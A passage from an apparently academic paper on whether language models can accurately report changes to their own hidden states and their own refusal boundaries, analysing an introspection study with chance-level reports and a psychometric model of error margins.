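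### Reports that do not follow the state

Some self-reports have no pattern to explain. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered hidden states in eight open models, left them unaltered in matched sham runs, and asked each model whether its computation had changed. In the largest part of the study, with 11,216 pairs of runs on two models, the reports distinguished real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.5007, which is almost exactly chance.

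A result close to chance can simply mean that a study was too small. Ferrara therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a stated size. The test ruled out an advantage of 0.15 percentage points of AUROC or more. Two controls show that the task was possible. Linear probes detected the change from the hidden states with 95.8% accuracy in a Qwen model and 75.0% in a Mistral model, and made no errors on the test cases when applied to later layers. A copy of the Qwen model that Ferrara had trained to report such changes was correct on all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with alterations that were not used in its training.

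Reports like these form a flat line in the response function. A flat line could come from automatic answers (γ + λ = 1), a very large σ, or a criterion beyond every case in the test, and fitting the function cannot distinguish these explanations. Qwen answered that nothing had changed on almost every trial, so it was wrong about nearly every real alteration and right about nearly every sham. A constant answer gives this result whether or not anything inside the model varies with the alteration, so the errors carry no information about distance, even though they might look like extreme bias. In the abstention experiment, by contrast, the choices varied with the margin.

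Ferrara's data hint that Qwen's confidence orders the cases even though its answer stays the same. Its stated confidence in its reports was lower after a real alteration, and separated real from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.647. This could mean that the criterion is shifted beyond all the tested cases. It could equally mean that Qwen loses confidence whenever something disturbs the computation, without having access to the alteration itself. Plotting the logit margin between "yes" and "no" against the strength of the alteration would be a better test than counting the answers.

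The bound on the effect is narrow because about two-thirds of the pairs came from Qwen, and a report that hardly ever varies has an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 with very little sampling error. The bound applies to the words of the report and doesn't limit what a graded signal might contain. Ferrara had only 508 usable pairs across all eight models, which also averaged out at chance but left much more uncertainty about each model. Counting unusable answers as reports of no change, instead of dropping those pairs, moved the pooled d′ in the larger study from +0.004 to −0.122. Neither value suggests any ability to report the alterations, but the difference is far larger than the effect the study was designed to bound.

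### Clustering and margins for error

Suppose a study of refusal reports finds clustering with little bias or uniform noise. The estimate of α is close to zero, γ and λ are small, and σ is well above what error in the distance could produce. The model then often gives the same report about requests on opposite sides of the boundary when both are near it, so by the safety standard even its true reports there are not knowledge. Once someone chooses an acceptable error rate, the curve gives the width of the margin, which is therefore partly a convention. With σ = 1, errors fall below 5% at a distance of 1.64 and below 1% at 2.33.

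The result would not show that the principle is true. Berker and Srinivasan disagree about whether a reporter who switches at exactly the right point has knowledge. Error rates can show how close a model comes to being such a reporter, but they can't settle that disagreement. As with the neurofeedback labels, clustering would not be evidence of privileged access either.

The principle also allows error patterns other than clustering, and we should expect one of these from a careful reporter. The biased reporter with α = 1 and σ = 0.25 practically never says "yes" about a request it would help with, so each "yes" is safe, but its "no" reports are unreliable. A model that said "yes" only when it knew it would refuse, and "no" otherwise, would have to say "no" near the boundary, so its criterion would lie on the refusing side. The Qwen model's choices about abstaining follow this pattern, with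 hardly any mistakes among the answers it gave and many among those it withheld. Someone who counted only clustered errors as a sign of a margin would overlook this case.

Training can help show whether the width reflects a lasting limit. When Dong and colleagues trained four models on the correct answers about tools, the fitted curves became much steeper on new questions of the same kind. The slope for one Qwen model rose from 0.47 to 1.09. If self-reports of refusal sharpened in the same way, the original σ would describe the model's reports before training, not a fixed limit on what it could report. Williamson's argument suggests that some margin would remain however long the training continued, at least for a reporter that tends to answer alike in similar cases. A study could track σ only down to the error in the distance measure, below which it could not distinguish a very small margin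 from none.
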